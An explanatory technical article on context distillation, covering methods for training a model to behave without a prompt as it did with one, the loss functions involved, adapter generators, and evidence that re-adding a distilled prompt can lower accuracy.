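# Context distillation: moving behavior induced by prompts, constitutions and multi-agent systems into model weights

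## What it means to move a behavior from a prompt into a model's weights

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without special instructions as it does with them. A developer collects a model's output under a long prompt that works well, then trains the same model, or a smaller one, to produce similar output without the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method under that name in 2021. Others have since tried to do the same with more than prompts, including written statements of principle, the control software around a model, and teams of models working together.

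### Weights, context and fine-tuning

A language model continues text by assigning a probability, at each step, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use it. The context is the text the model is processing at that step, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents, and the reply so far. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for Claude users, traces everything Claude can draw on to one of these two sources.

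A model with weights $\theta$ gives an answer $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$ when a prompt $c$ comes before a question $x$. Prompting changes $c$, while fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on additional examples, changes $\theta$.

Behavior set by a prompt disappears with the prompt because reading $c$ does not change $\theta$. Once $c$ is gone, the model is back to $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is easy to miss in chat products because their software keeps resending the text. By default, Anthropic's API does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the developer sends the full history each time. Even an assistant that remembers a preference across conversations usually does so by saving a note and adding it to the later conversation's context.

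Unwanted behavior also depends on text in the context window. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined models whose answers had shifted under false claims and pressure earlier in a conversation. Deleting or truncating that history restored the original behavior in all 14 test pairs, and replacing it with a neutral summary did so in 11. Adding a corrective instruction while leaving the history in place often failed.

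Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's text does not have the same effect as giving it the prompt. Fine-tuning makes similar texts more probable, whereas a prompt changes the probabilities of what follows it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which introduced context distillation, illustrates the difference with a list of numbers. A model shown 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63 assigns very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on that list is not especially likely to start with 64, though it will continue counting if someone begins a sequence.

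So context distillation trains on the prompt's effects. A teacher, which has the prompt, supplies answers or probabilities over possible answers, and a student, which lacks the prompt, learns to match them. The aim is new weights $\theta'$ for which

$$p_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx p_\theta(y \mid c, x),$$

and training gets there by shrinking some measure of the distance between the two sides. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the basic setup, teacher and student are the same model, and only the teacher has access to the prompt. They can also be different models, say a large teacher and a small student.

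*Prompt Distillation*, a tutorial from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a small example. Its prompt contains about 245 words of rules for sorting text into 13 labels, 12 of them languages. With those rules in context, a small open model acting as the teacher labeled 12 sentences and got 10 right, mislabeling Turkish as English and Urdu as Arabic. The student model then trained on those sentences and the teacher's labels, including the errors, without ever seeing the rules. On 12 new sentences, the student also got 10 right and made the same two mistakes with Turkish and Urdu.

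### Prompts, constitutions and orchestration

A scaffold here means any outside support that brings out a behavior. Many people use the word more narrowly. AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding*, for example, applies it to code built around a language model to extend what it can do. The wider definition is useful here because a page of instructions and a control program both raise the question of what behavior remains without them.

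The simplest scaffold is a written prompt, like the language rules above. A prompt can also consist of examples. Askell and colleagues used 14 fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models with this prompt often avoided harmful behavior. A prompt can evidently produce behavior that it doesn't spell out, which makes it harder to say which behavior training should preserve.

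A constitution is a written set of principles meant to govern a model's conduct across all its conversations. Suppose a developer writes that the model should be frank with adults about risks they choose to run themselves, and should protect other people from harm. The model should then answer a question about a week-long fast very differently from one about disabling a neighbor's brakes, though neither topic appears in the document. A checker can mark each answer under the language rules right or wrong, but under a constitution it has to judge how well the model applied general principles to cases nobody listed.

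Orchestration is the set of rules or software that determines which model acts, when, and on what information. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI scaffolding* describes loops in which a model generates its own next prompt from its earlier actions and observations, and arrangements in which several models share a task. For instance, a program might send a bug report to one copy of a model, pass the resulting patch to another copy that only looks for mistakes, run the tests, and return any failure to the first copy. The plan is in the program, not in either copy's context. The program is part of the harness, the software that keeps state, calls tools and checks answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, cite earlier studies in which an agent's behavior changed substantially with its harness while the model stayed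 the same.

### Why developers want to remove scaffolds, and what they give up

The most obvious reason to move a behavior into the weights is to save the time, computing power and money spent on processing a long prompt. Unless the software can reuse earlier computation, the model processes the whole prompt again at every request. AI firms also often charge by the token, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. In the Thinking Machines tutorial, the teacher processes about 245 words of rules before each question, while the student's training examples are 23 to 33 tokens long, including both question and answer. Orchestration takes even more computation, since one answer may need several calls to a model.

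Prompts also take up room in a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Askell and colleagues' models had a window of 8,192 tokens. At the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words, a 4,600-word prompt would fill three quarters of it. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, so this is much less of a problem now, although long histories and search results also take up space.

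Distillation also helps keep a prompt's wording secret. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the exposure of sensitive instructions to end users among the drawbacks of keeping a prompt in place. But distillation doesn't hide the behavior, so competitors can still query the model repeatedly and train their own on its outputs, a practice listed in the USCC glossary.

Persistence is probably the most interesting reason to move a behavior into the weights. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that whatever a model works out during a session disappears when the context resets, so it has to learn the same thing from the prompt every time. They had a model extract general lessons from problems it had attempted, then trained those lessons into the weights.

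Moving a behavior into the weights also has drawbacks. People can read a prompt and fix a bad rule by deleting a line, whereas the same fix in the weights takes another round of training and some checking of what else changed. Badhe and Shah argue in *Prompt-Level Distillation* for keeping the instructions in the prompt, because fine-tuning a smaller model often sacrifices interpretability and adds overhead. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) adds that ordinary context distillation needs a separate training run for every new context, which is too slow for interactive use. Distillation therefore looks best suited to a stable scaffold that the developer would otherwise load many times.

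### The withdrawal test

A model has internalized a behavior if the behavior once depended on a scaffold and persists after the scaffold is gone. Checking this takes a withdrawal test, which compares performance with and without the scaffold, before and after training. That makes four scores. Here is an invented example, for a model that answers 100 questions with and without a prompt:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
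|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52 | 80 |
| After training | 76 | 78 |

Before training, the prompt raises the model's score by 28 points. Training raises the score without the prompt by 24 points, about 86 percent of the prompt's original benefit, so the model has internalized most of the behavior. Putting the prompt back after training adds only 2 points.

Without the 52, the untrained model's score with no prompt, nobody can tell from the 76 and the 80 whether there was anything to internalize. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 71.2 percent on medical questions without a prompt and 71.4 percent with one optimized for the task, so no score after training could be evidence that this model had internalized that prompt. The Thinking Machines tutorial gives no score for the untrained model without the rules, and a model that could already tell French from Hindi might have gotten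 10 out of 12 right unaided. The matching mistakes look like better evidence of copying than the matching totals do, but they are also ambiguous, because the untrained model might have mislabeled Turkish and Urdu too.

A score much higher than 78 with the prompt would mean that the trained model still relies on it. A much lower score would mean that training had made the prompt harmful, which Wang and colleagues observed in more than half of their configurations.

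Even accurate scores can mislead about how much of a prompt's effect was distilled when the student outscores the teacher. One of Ye and colleagues' models, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 68.4 percent on medical questions without the prompt, 72.2 percent with it, and 76.7 percent without it after distillation. The prompt's effect can't account for all of that gain. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar surplus in their mathematics and game experiments to extra training data that the student sees and the original model never did. To separate the two effects, one could train a control student for the same amount of time on the same questions, using a teacher with no prompt.

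Moving a behavior from a prompt into a model's weights resembles genetic assimilation in biology, in which a trait that first appears only under an environmental trigger comes, after generations of selection, to appear without it. *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues, 2025) recounts the classic case, Conrad Waddington's fruit flies. Their altered wing veins at first required a heat shock during development but eventually appeared without one. A distilled model similarly shows a behavior without the prompt that first induced it.

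### When the scaffold is a group

Withdrawing a prompt means deleting its text. With a group of models, there are two things to remove, the other members and the program that coordinates them, and removing one leads to a quite different idea of what it means to move the group's behavior into weights than removing the other.

Five copies of a model might review a 500-page contract together, with an orchestrating program that assigns each copy 100 pages and merges their lists of problems. A developer might then train one model to take the whole contract and return the merged list, so that the other four copies and the program are no longer needed. The withdrawal test barely changes. It scores one model working alone, before and after training, and compares it with the full group.

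Or the developer might keep all five copies and drop only the program. The copies share a message channel, and nobody assigns pages. Each copy has been trained, for instance, to announce which pages it will take, skip pages that another copy has claimed, and merge the lists if nobody else has started. Together, these behaviors recreate the division of labor. This is endogenization, in which a group comes to produce for itself an organization first imposed from outside. Here the test has to score the group with and without the program. The score before training matters at least as much as it did for a prompt, since capable models may well divide up a contract sensibly without special training.

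A model that succeeds at one may still fail at the other. Five copies of the trained solo reviewer in one channel may each read all 500 pages, repeating the same work. A member of the self-organizing group, given the contract alone, may claim its 100 pages and stop. Neither model is defective, but they learned different things, and "the group's behavior is now in the weights" could describe both.

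Luo and colleagues' survey counts knowledge as distilled when it remains available to the student after access to the teacher ends, whether it is stored in a model, in reusable objects such as notes and tools, or in the harness. Saving the page-assigning program for next time would count as distillation under that definition but not as internalization, because the saved program is still a scaffold and the behavior stops when someone deletes it.

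Endogenization also comes in degrees. Without their program, the five reviewers still depend on a message channel and on someone's decision to use five of them. An experimenter who reports that a group organizes itself therefore has to specify what external structure remained, because a channel that enforces turn-taking or a shared task list with a column for names already does part of the orchestrator's job.

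## Methods that train a model to act as if the prompt were there

Context distillation methods differ mainly in where the training text comes from and how they measure the gap between the prompted and unprompted models. Both choices affect which parts of the prompted behavior the student learns.

### Matching the prompted model on ordinary text

The original version, from Askell and colleagues, used text that already existed. It minimizes

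$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is a passage from a large corpus, and $p_\theta$ is the student. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $v$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

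It equals zero when the two distributions agree exactly, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes its value.

The training data came from putting a 4,600-word prompt in front of each passage and running the result once through a model with 52 billion parameters. The data recorded the model's 50 most probable next tokens at every position in the passage, with their log-probabilities, and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. Students of every size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, then processed the same passages without the prompt and were trained to match the stored probabilities. Half the passages were general pretraining text, and half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the answers labeled as the assistant's to make them look more like the conversations in the prompt.

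This takes little compute, because no model has to generate text and a single pass by the teacher can be used to train every student. But the students only learn how the prompt changes the probabilities of the next word in text that other people wrote, such as forum answers, which isn't what the prompted model would have written. Imitating a much larger model also usually improves a small one even without a prompt, so the smaller students' gains mix that effect with the prompt's.

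Fine-tuning on the prompt's own text has the drawback shown in the counting example, and it also overfits easily because the prompt is only a few thousand words long. In a test of about 200 questions, where models chose the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt. The advantage shrank a lot when two short example conversations preceded each question. Much of what distillation added may therefore have been the expectation of a conversation with a helpful assistant, which two examples can also supply.

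In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt itself did. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time, so distillation seems to have lost a little of the prompt's benefit. We can't infer from the 53 percent what share of that benefit survived, because the comparison did not include an unprompted model, which would probably not have kept to the dialogue format.

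Askell and colleagues also checked for an "alignment tax", a drop in general ability that comes with better behavior. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompted and distilled models both did slightly worse than the plain model, by roughly the same amount at every size. One would expect this from a training loss that rewards copying all of the prompt's effects, including unwanted ones. I wouldn't read much into the size of the tax, though, because changing the passages' punctuation and layout moved Lambada scores far more than the prompt did.

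### Letting the student keep a short prompt and skip the working

Askell's student sees no instructions at all, and it copies the teacher's distribution over the whole text. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, relaxed both conditions. Their method needs a supply of task inputs $x$, a long template that turns each input into the teacher's prompt, a short template that does the same for the student, and a rule $f$ that extracts the part of the teacher's output worth learning. The teacher writes an output $y$, and training maximizes

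$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\big[\log P_{\text{student}}\big(f(y) \mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\big].$$

In practice, they matched probabilities token by token. They estimated the teacher's distribution at each position from 100 sampled tokens, because storing probabilities for the full vocabulary took too much memory.

Take addition. The teacher gets two numbers and writes out the sum digit by digit in a scratchpad, then states the total. The rule $f$ throws the scratchpad away. The student sees the two numbers and learns to produce the total immediately. (The same rule could discard the intermediate steps of a harness and keep its final output.)

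| What the teacher had | Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description and four examples | Rouge-L | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | Accuracy, % | 0 | 94.7 | 93 |
| Four SQL examples | Exact match, % | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 |
| Eight SQL examples | Exact match, % | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The top row averages ten language tasks, scored by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The student recovered about three quarters of the improvement that the instructions had produced, while processing about 11 times fewer tokens. Its starting score was only 9.0 because it saw just the raw input and had no way to know which task to do. This row therefore mostly measures whether a model can store the identity of a task in its weights.

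The addition result looks like the most impressive, but the scratchpad skill didn't come from a prompt alone. Snell and colleagues had first fine-tuned the teacher, a small model, on 500 worked sums. Still, distillation was a better way to teach a model to add without writing out the steps. Training first on scratchpads and then on bare answers reached only 72 percent accuracy, and training on both together reached 61 percent. They then repeated the exercise with a far larger general-purpose model, mixing in 65,536 ordinary instruction examples so that it wouldn't forget its other skills. Its accuracy on direct 8-digit addition rose only from 1 to 17 percent. Accuracy on simple word problems that required adding two numbers rose from 17 to 30 percent, so some of the skill carried over to questions the training hadn't covered.

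The last two rows use SPIDER, a dataset of English questions paired with SQL database queries. Fine-tuning directly on the same eight examples gave 18.9 percent, against 27.9 for distillation. Distillation probably did better partly because the teacher, with the eight examples in its prompt, could label many newly generated questions, so the student had far more than eight to practice on. Distillation also let the student learn from more examples than fit in one prompt. With databases so large that only four examples fit, a student that learned from a teacher seeing random sets of four out of eight scored 16.2 percent, up from 14.2.

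The gain from distilling a prompt seems to be limited by how much the prompt helps the teacher. Snell and colleagues tested this by distilling only explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong. Across ten tasks, the gain from distillation correlated with the gain from putting the explanations in the prompt ($r = 0.75$).

One of their experiments shows that a distilled behavior can pass the obvious test and still depend on something other than the instruction it was supposed to replace. They trained a student to do one of four tasks depending on a number in its prompt, such as "[0]" for one kind of classification and "[1]" for another, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. The student then got 68 percent right with the correct new number, but also 61 percent with a wrong one. Each number had appeared only with its own task's inputs, so the student had learned to recognize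 the inputs and ignore the number. When the training data paired every number with every kind of input, accuracy was 70 percent with the correct number and 16 percent with a wrong one.

### Training on the student's own answers

Snell's student is trained off-policy, on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, its training contains no examples of how to continue from there. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes the on-policy remedy, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it.

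Ye and colleagues applied this to context distillation. The student writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$ with no prompt. The teacher then processes the prompt $c$, the question and the student's answer, and assigns its own probabilities at each position. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S_t\,\|\,T_t)\right],$$

where the average runs over answers that the student samples, $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, $S_t$ is the student's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $T_t$ is the teacher's. Both depend on the question and the answer so far, but only $T_t$ depends on the prompt. Askell's order of the two distributions, with the teacher first, is the forward KL divergence. Here the student comes first, which makes it the reverse KL. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this the default objective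 for on-policy work. It amounts to rewarding each token the student wrote by the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability for it and the student's.

One of Ye and colleagues' prompts is a short paragraph with instructions to answer medical questions carefully and give a rationale for each answer. If the student picks option B and stops, the teacher, which has this prompt in its context, assigns a low probability to stopping there. Training therefore makes the student less likely to stop at that point and more likely to explain its answer.

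The other main experiment distilled lessons that a model had written for itself. The model solved 30 problems in sequence, without access to the correct answers, and after each one it wrote down general advice for later. The collected advice, up to 16,384 tokens for mathematics, became the prompt. Some of it was inaccurate. One lesson for Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a small grid without falling into holes, describes the holes as walls, though it says to avoid them. Putting the lessons in the prompt raised a model's mathematics score from 75.1 to 77.4 percent, while putting in the raw solutions instead lowered it to 70.5 percent.

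The table shows accuracy in percent. The prompt in the last three rows is the best-scoring set of lessons out of 300.

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Spotting abusive text, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
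| Spotting abusive text, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Spotting abusive text, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

On-policy training comes out ahead in seven of the eight rows. I think the direction is believable, but the size of the lead is not very certain. Each game had 128 test cases, so the 2.3-point lead on Sokoban is a difference of three test cases. Ye and colleagues also saved a copy of the student every two steps and chose among the copies by their accuracy on the test set. This inflates the scores of trained models relative to an untrained model, which has only one version to test. Along with the extra training data already mentioned, it may explain some of the students' lead over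 the prompted model in both distillation columns.

The 30.7 in the fourth row is also odd, since guessing on yes-or-no questions should score higher. The unprompted model may often have failed to answer in a form the grader could read, in which case much of the apparent gain comes from better formatting.

On Sokoban, the student scored 53.9 percent when the teacher's weights were fixed and 18.8 percent when the teacher was updated along with the student, apparently because the changing teacher made training unstable. Training on Frozen Lake lowered the student's score on a separate test of following instructions from 67.3 to 67.1 percent with on-policy training, and to 65.1 percent with off-policy training. When the student was trained on mathematics instead, the difference between the two methods on that test was negligible.

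In one clear case, distillation helped where a prompt could not. Lessons written by an 8-billion-parameter model lowered smaller models' scores when added to their prompts. Distilling the lessons through the larger model, which could use them, raised the smaller models' scores.

### How the choice of loss can erase a minority view

Suppose a question has two defensible answers, A and B, and the next token commits the reply to one of them. The prompted teacher gives A a probability of 0.49, B 0.49, and nonsense 0.02. Suppose also that the student is too limited to copy this distribution exactly and can learn only one of two compromises. An even student gives each of the three a probability of 1/3, while a one-sided student gives A 0.96, and B and nonsense 0.02 each.

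| | View A | View B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Even student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| One-sided student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Lower is better, and the unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Forward KL favors the even student and reverse KL the one-sided student. The reason is in the weights of the sum. For the one-sided student, forward KL is

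$$0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.96} + 0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.02} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.02} \approx -0.33 + 1.57 + 0 = 1.24.$$

Nearly all of the forward KL comes from view B, because forward KL weights each option by the probability the teacher gives it, and so heavily penalizes leaving out something the teacher often says. Reverse KL weights each option by the probability the student gives it, so an option the student has dropped barely counts. It instead penalizes the even student's nonsense, which contributes 0.94 on its own.

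In this example the teacher gives both views equally often, and which one survives could depend on where the student started. The outcome is more predictable when the split is unequal. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.28 and nonsense 0.02, reverse KL is 0.25 for the one-sided student and 0.75 for the even one, so it favors the student that almost never expresses B. Forward KL still favors the even student, at 0.41 against 0.52.

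Reverse KL also has an advantage here. Ye and colleagues argue that a student trained with forward KL, when it can't fully model the teacher, spreads probability over outputs it shouldn't produce. The even student in the table does this, producing nonsense a third of the time. I would choose the one-sided student for a medical question with one right answer, but not for a prompt meant to elicit a range of opinions. The arithmetic is only a reason to check whether on-policy distillation loses minority views in practice. Ye and colleagues' results can't show whether it does, because none of their tasks has more than one right answer or rewards variety.

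With a single prompt, a student flexible enough to copy the teacher exactly brings both losses to zero, and the problem goes away. *Flux-OPD* (2026) considers a teacher whose context varies, and averages the reverse KL over many contexts. The best possible student for that loss has probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across contexts. With forward KL, they would be the ordinary average. Suppose the teacher is given three roles, and picks A with probability 0.99 in two of them and B with probability 0.99 in the third. The ordinary average gives B a probability of 0.34, close to the one-third of roles that favor it. The geometric mean gives B only 0.18, however capable the student is.

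Summing the loss over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut is to keep only the $K$ tokens to which the student currently gives the highest probability. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes this with $K$ set to 16, and Ye and colleagues kept 256. The shortcut may make things worse, because a token outside the student's top $K$ adds nothing to the loss, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Askell and colleagues also truncated, but by the teacher's ranking, so tokens the teacher gave high probability stayed in.

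On-policy text can be used without reverse KL, though the two are often presented together. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a forward-KL variant that also uses answers sampled from the student. A developer worried about losing minority views could try it, although a student that rarely starts to argue for a minority view would still get little practice in doing so. Ye and colleagues changed both the text source and the KL direction in their comparison with older methods, so their table doesn't show which change produced the gains.

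### Adapters written in one pass

*Doc-to-LoRA* replaces the separate training run for each new prompt with a single pass through another network.

A LoRA adapter is a small add-on to a frozen model. For a weight matrix $W$, it supplies two thin matrices whose product adjusts it, $W' = W + \alpha BA$, so that a developer can store and swap the change separately. *Doc-to-LoRA* trains a network $H_\phi$ to read a document $c$ and output the matrices directly. The loss is context distillation again, averaged over a very large collection of documents, questions and teacher answers:

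$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Only $\phi$ changes during training. The expensive part happens once, and after that each new document costs one pass.

An early test hid a four-digit number in filler text. The generator cut each long document into pieces, made an adapter for each piece, and joined the adapters. It was trained only on documents of up to 256 tokens, but its adapters let a model with an 8,000-token window recall the number almost perfectly from documents of up to about 40,000 tokens.

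Real documents were harder. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5 percent of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On a subset of 100 SQuAD examples, the adapter took about a tenth of a second to produce and reached a relative score of 0.866. Ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes and reached 0.650. The comparison was designed to favor speed, and Charakorn and colleagues, who built *Doc-to-LoRA*, expect ordinary distillation to overtake it given hundreds or thousands of questions per document.

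*Doc-to-LoRA* did less well in a later comparison. *Encode Once, Answer Many* introduces a rival generator, CLIK, which produces all the adapter's matrices jointly so that different layers can coordinate. It retrained *Doc-to-LoRA* on a different base model and only on general web text, whereas the original training mix had also included SQuAD-style data. On SQuAD, with an instruction to output only the answer, the F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) was 15.1 for the model without the passage, 29.6 with *Doc-to-LoRA*, 46.3 with CLIK and 71.1 with the passage in the prompt. The *Doc-to-LoRA* answers usually contained the right words (79 percent recall) but also many others (20 percent precision).

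A high F1 score also doesn't show that the answer came from the document, since the model may have known it already. The CLIK experiments therefore included pairs of passages that were identical except for one invented fact, such as a made-up name. The adapted model gave the correct invented fact 43.2 percent of the time with *Doc-to-LoRA* and 72.5 percent with CLIK, compared with 93.8 percent when the passage was in the prompt. When the passage contradicted a well-known fact, models with *Doc-to-LoRA* adapters gave the well-known fact more often (55.4 percent) than the passage's version (37.9 percent). The adapters store a good deal of information but don't reliably override what the weights already contain, which a developer distilling instructions would often want them to do.

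Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts. *Doc-to-LoRA* names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for the method, but its closest test of an instruction is an experiment that put the question into the adapter and left the document in the prompt. The model found the right content fairly often, with recall of 0.587, but added so much extra text that precision was only 0.044. This result is encouraging for a generator trained only on documents, but it is far from a usable replacement for a prompt.

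Adapters are also awkward to revise. In the CLIK experiments, the SQuAD score fell from 46.3 to 25.2 when an existing adapter was updated after each turn of a conversation without rereading the original document. Generating a new adapter from the document and the whole conversation worked, but the computation required grows with the length of the conversation, which the method was partly meant to avoid.

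### Matching answers without matching the computation

Every loss so far compares output probabilities, which a model could match while computing them quite differently inside. There is some evidence that prompting and training differ in this way. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared a model that learns a task from its prompt with one fine-tuned to give the desired responses. They found distinct patterns of activations, the intermediate values a network computes, and concluded that the two methods adapt the model through different mechanisms. They proposed ICL Activation Alignment, a form of self-distillation intended to bring the prompted model's internal computation into fine-tuning.

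That comparison used ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what happens inside a student trained with a KL loss, though a KL loss on outputs doesn't require the activations to match. The CLIK adapters suggest that a learned change can be concentrated in a small share of the parameters. Most of the variation between documents was in a single set of output-side matrices, and the rest of the adapter was nearly the same for every document. A version that generated only those matrices, about 7 percent of the parameters, scored 44.2 on SQuAD, against 46.3 for the full version, but lost more on questions that required combining several facts.

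Reaching the same answer through a different internal computation is harmless on the training questions, but it could matter on inputs that training never covered. One such input is the original prompt, which a student trained without it has no practice handling. Adding the prompt back sometimes lowers a distilled model's score.

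## Tests that bring the prompt back after training

A distilled student is meant to work without its prompt, but the prompt can easily return if a developer forgets to delete the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) or a user pastes in the same advice. Wang and colleagues found that this repetition often makes the student worse, though one would expect it to make little difference because the student has already learned what the prompt teaches.

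### Correct answers that the prompt overturns

Wang and colleagues trained students with on-policy context distillation in 14 configurations, each pairing a task with one of six models. Eight used system prompts for medical questions or for spotting abusive text, four used hints for the games Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and two used general advice on solving mathematics problems. They tested the student with and without the prompt every ten training steps, and averaged the last three tests instead of reporting the best one.

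Their main measure, harm, is the share of correct answers that the returning prompt overturns:

$$\text{Harm} = P(\text{wrong with the prompt} \mid \text{right without it}).$$

The table gives accuracy or win rate in percent. In the rows marked "taught by 4B", a small student learned from a larger teacher. In the other rows, the teacher and student started as the same model.

| Task and student | Before training, no prompt | Before training, prompt | After training, no prompt | After training, prompt | Harm |
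|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Abusive text, Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B taught by 4B | 27.3 | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
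| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B taught by 4B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |

Wang and colleagues sorted the configurations into three groups. In eight of the 14, the prompt lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell by more than three points in only four of these eight, and by about two points or less in the others. In a second group, which includes Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, the prompt still helped on balance, so the student had probably absorbed only part of it. In the rest, such as Qwen3-8B on abusive text, the prompt made little difference.

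The medical result for Llama-3.2-3B is probably the clearest. Without the prompt, the student got about 374 of 500 questions right. With the prompt back, it lost nearly 60 of those and gained about 11 others. The model always chose its most probable next token, so repeating the test without the prompt would have given the same answers, and the changes must come from the prompt. With the prompt, the student scored 65.3 percent, while the model before distillation had scored 73.2 percent. A developer who planned to keep the prompt would therefore have done better not to distill it.

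The game results are harder to interpret, because the models chose moves partly at random and played each board once. A model that won every board with a probability of 63.8 percent would, on a second attempt, lose 36 percent of the boards it had just won, even without hints. Real boards differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure, but much of the 41.2 percent harm rate on Frozen Lake must still be due to chance. Qwen3-4B won about 15 percent of those boards only with the hints and 26 percent only without them. Its overall win rate fell by 11.2 points, or about 14 games out of 128, which is better evidence that the hints hurt. Chance explains much less of the harm on Sokoban, where almost every game that Qwen3-4B won with the hints was one it also won without them.

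The Frozen Lake result also doesn't fit the explanation that a student does worse with hints because it has already absorbed them. Training did not measurably improve Qwen3-4B's play without hints, with a win rate of 65.6 percent before and 63.8 percent after. Hints raised its win rate by 10 points before training and lowered it by 11 points afterward.

One of the Sokoban hints may itself have caused problems. It ends with five moves that solve "the board shown", but the student played many different boards. Wang and colleagues did not test the hints without that line.

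### Why the training loss allows this, and how anchoring changes it

Write $q_x$ for the student's distribution over answers without the prompt, $q_{x,c}$ for its distribution with the prompt, and $T_c$ for the prompted teacher's. In this notation, the on-policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_x\,\|\,T_c)\big],$$

and $q_{x,c}$ appears nowhere in it. The same weights produce both distributions, so every update that improves $q_x$ also moves $q_{x,c}$, and nothing in the loss controls where it goes. Suppose a medical prompt asks for a rationale. Training makes the student more inclined to give one unasked, and then the returning prompt pushes further in the same direction, possibly producing an answer so long that it runs into the length limit. This is only one way it could go wrong, and Wang and colleagues did not establish the actual cause. They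 did find that harm on the abusive-text task grew with the size of the student, along with the average length of its answers, and they conjecture that small differences accumulate over more tokens.

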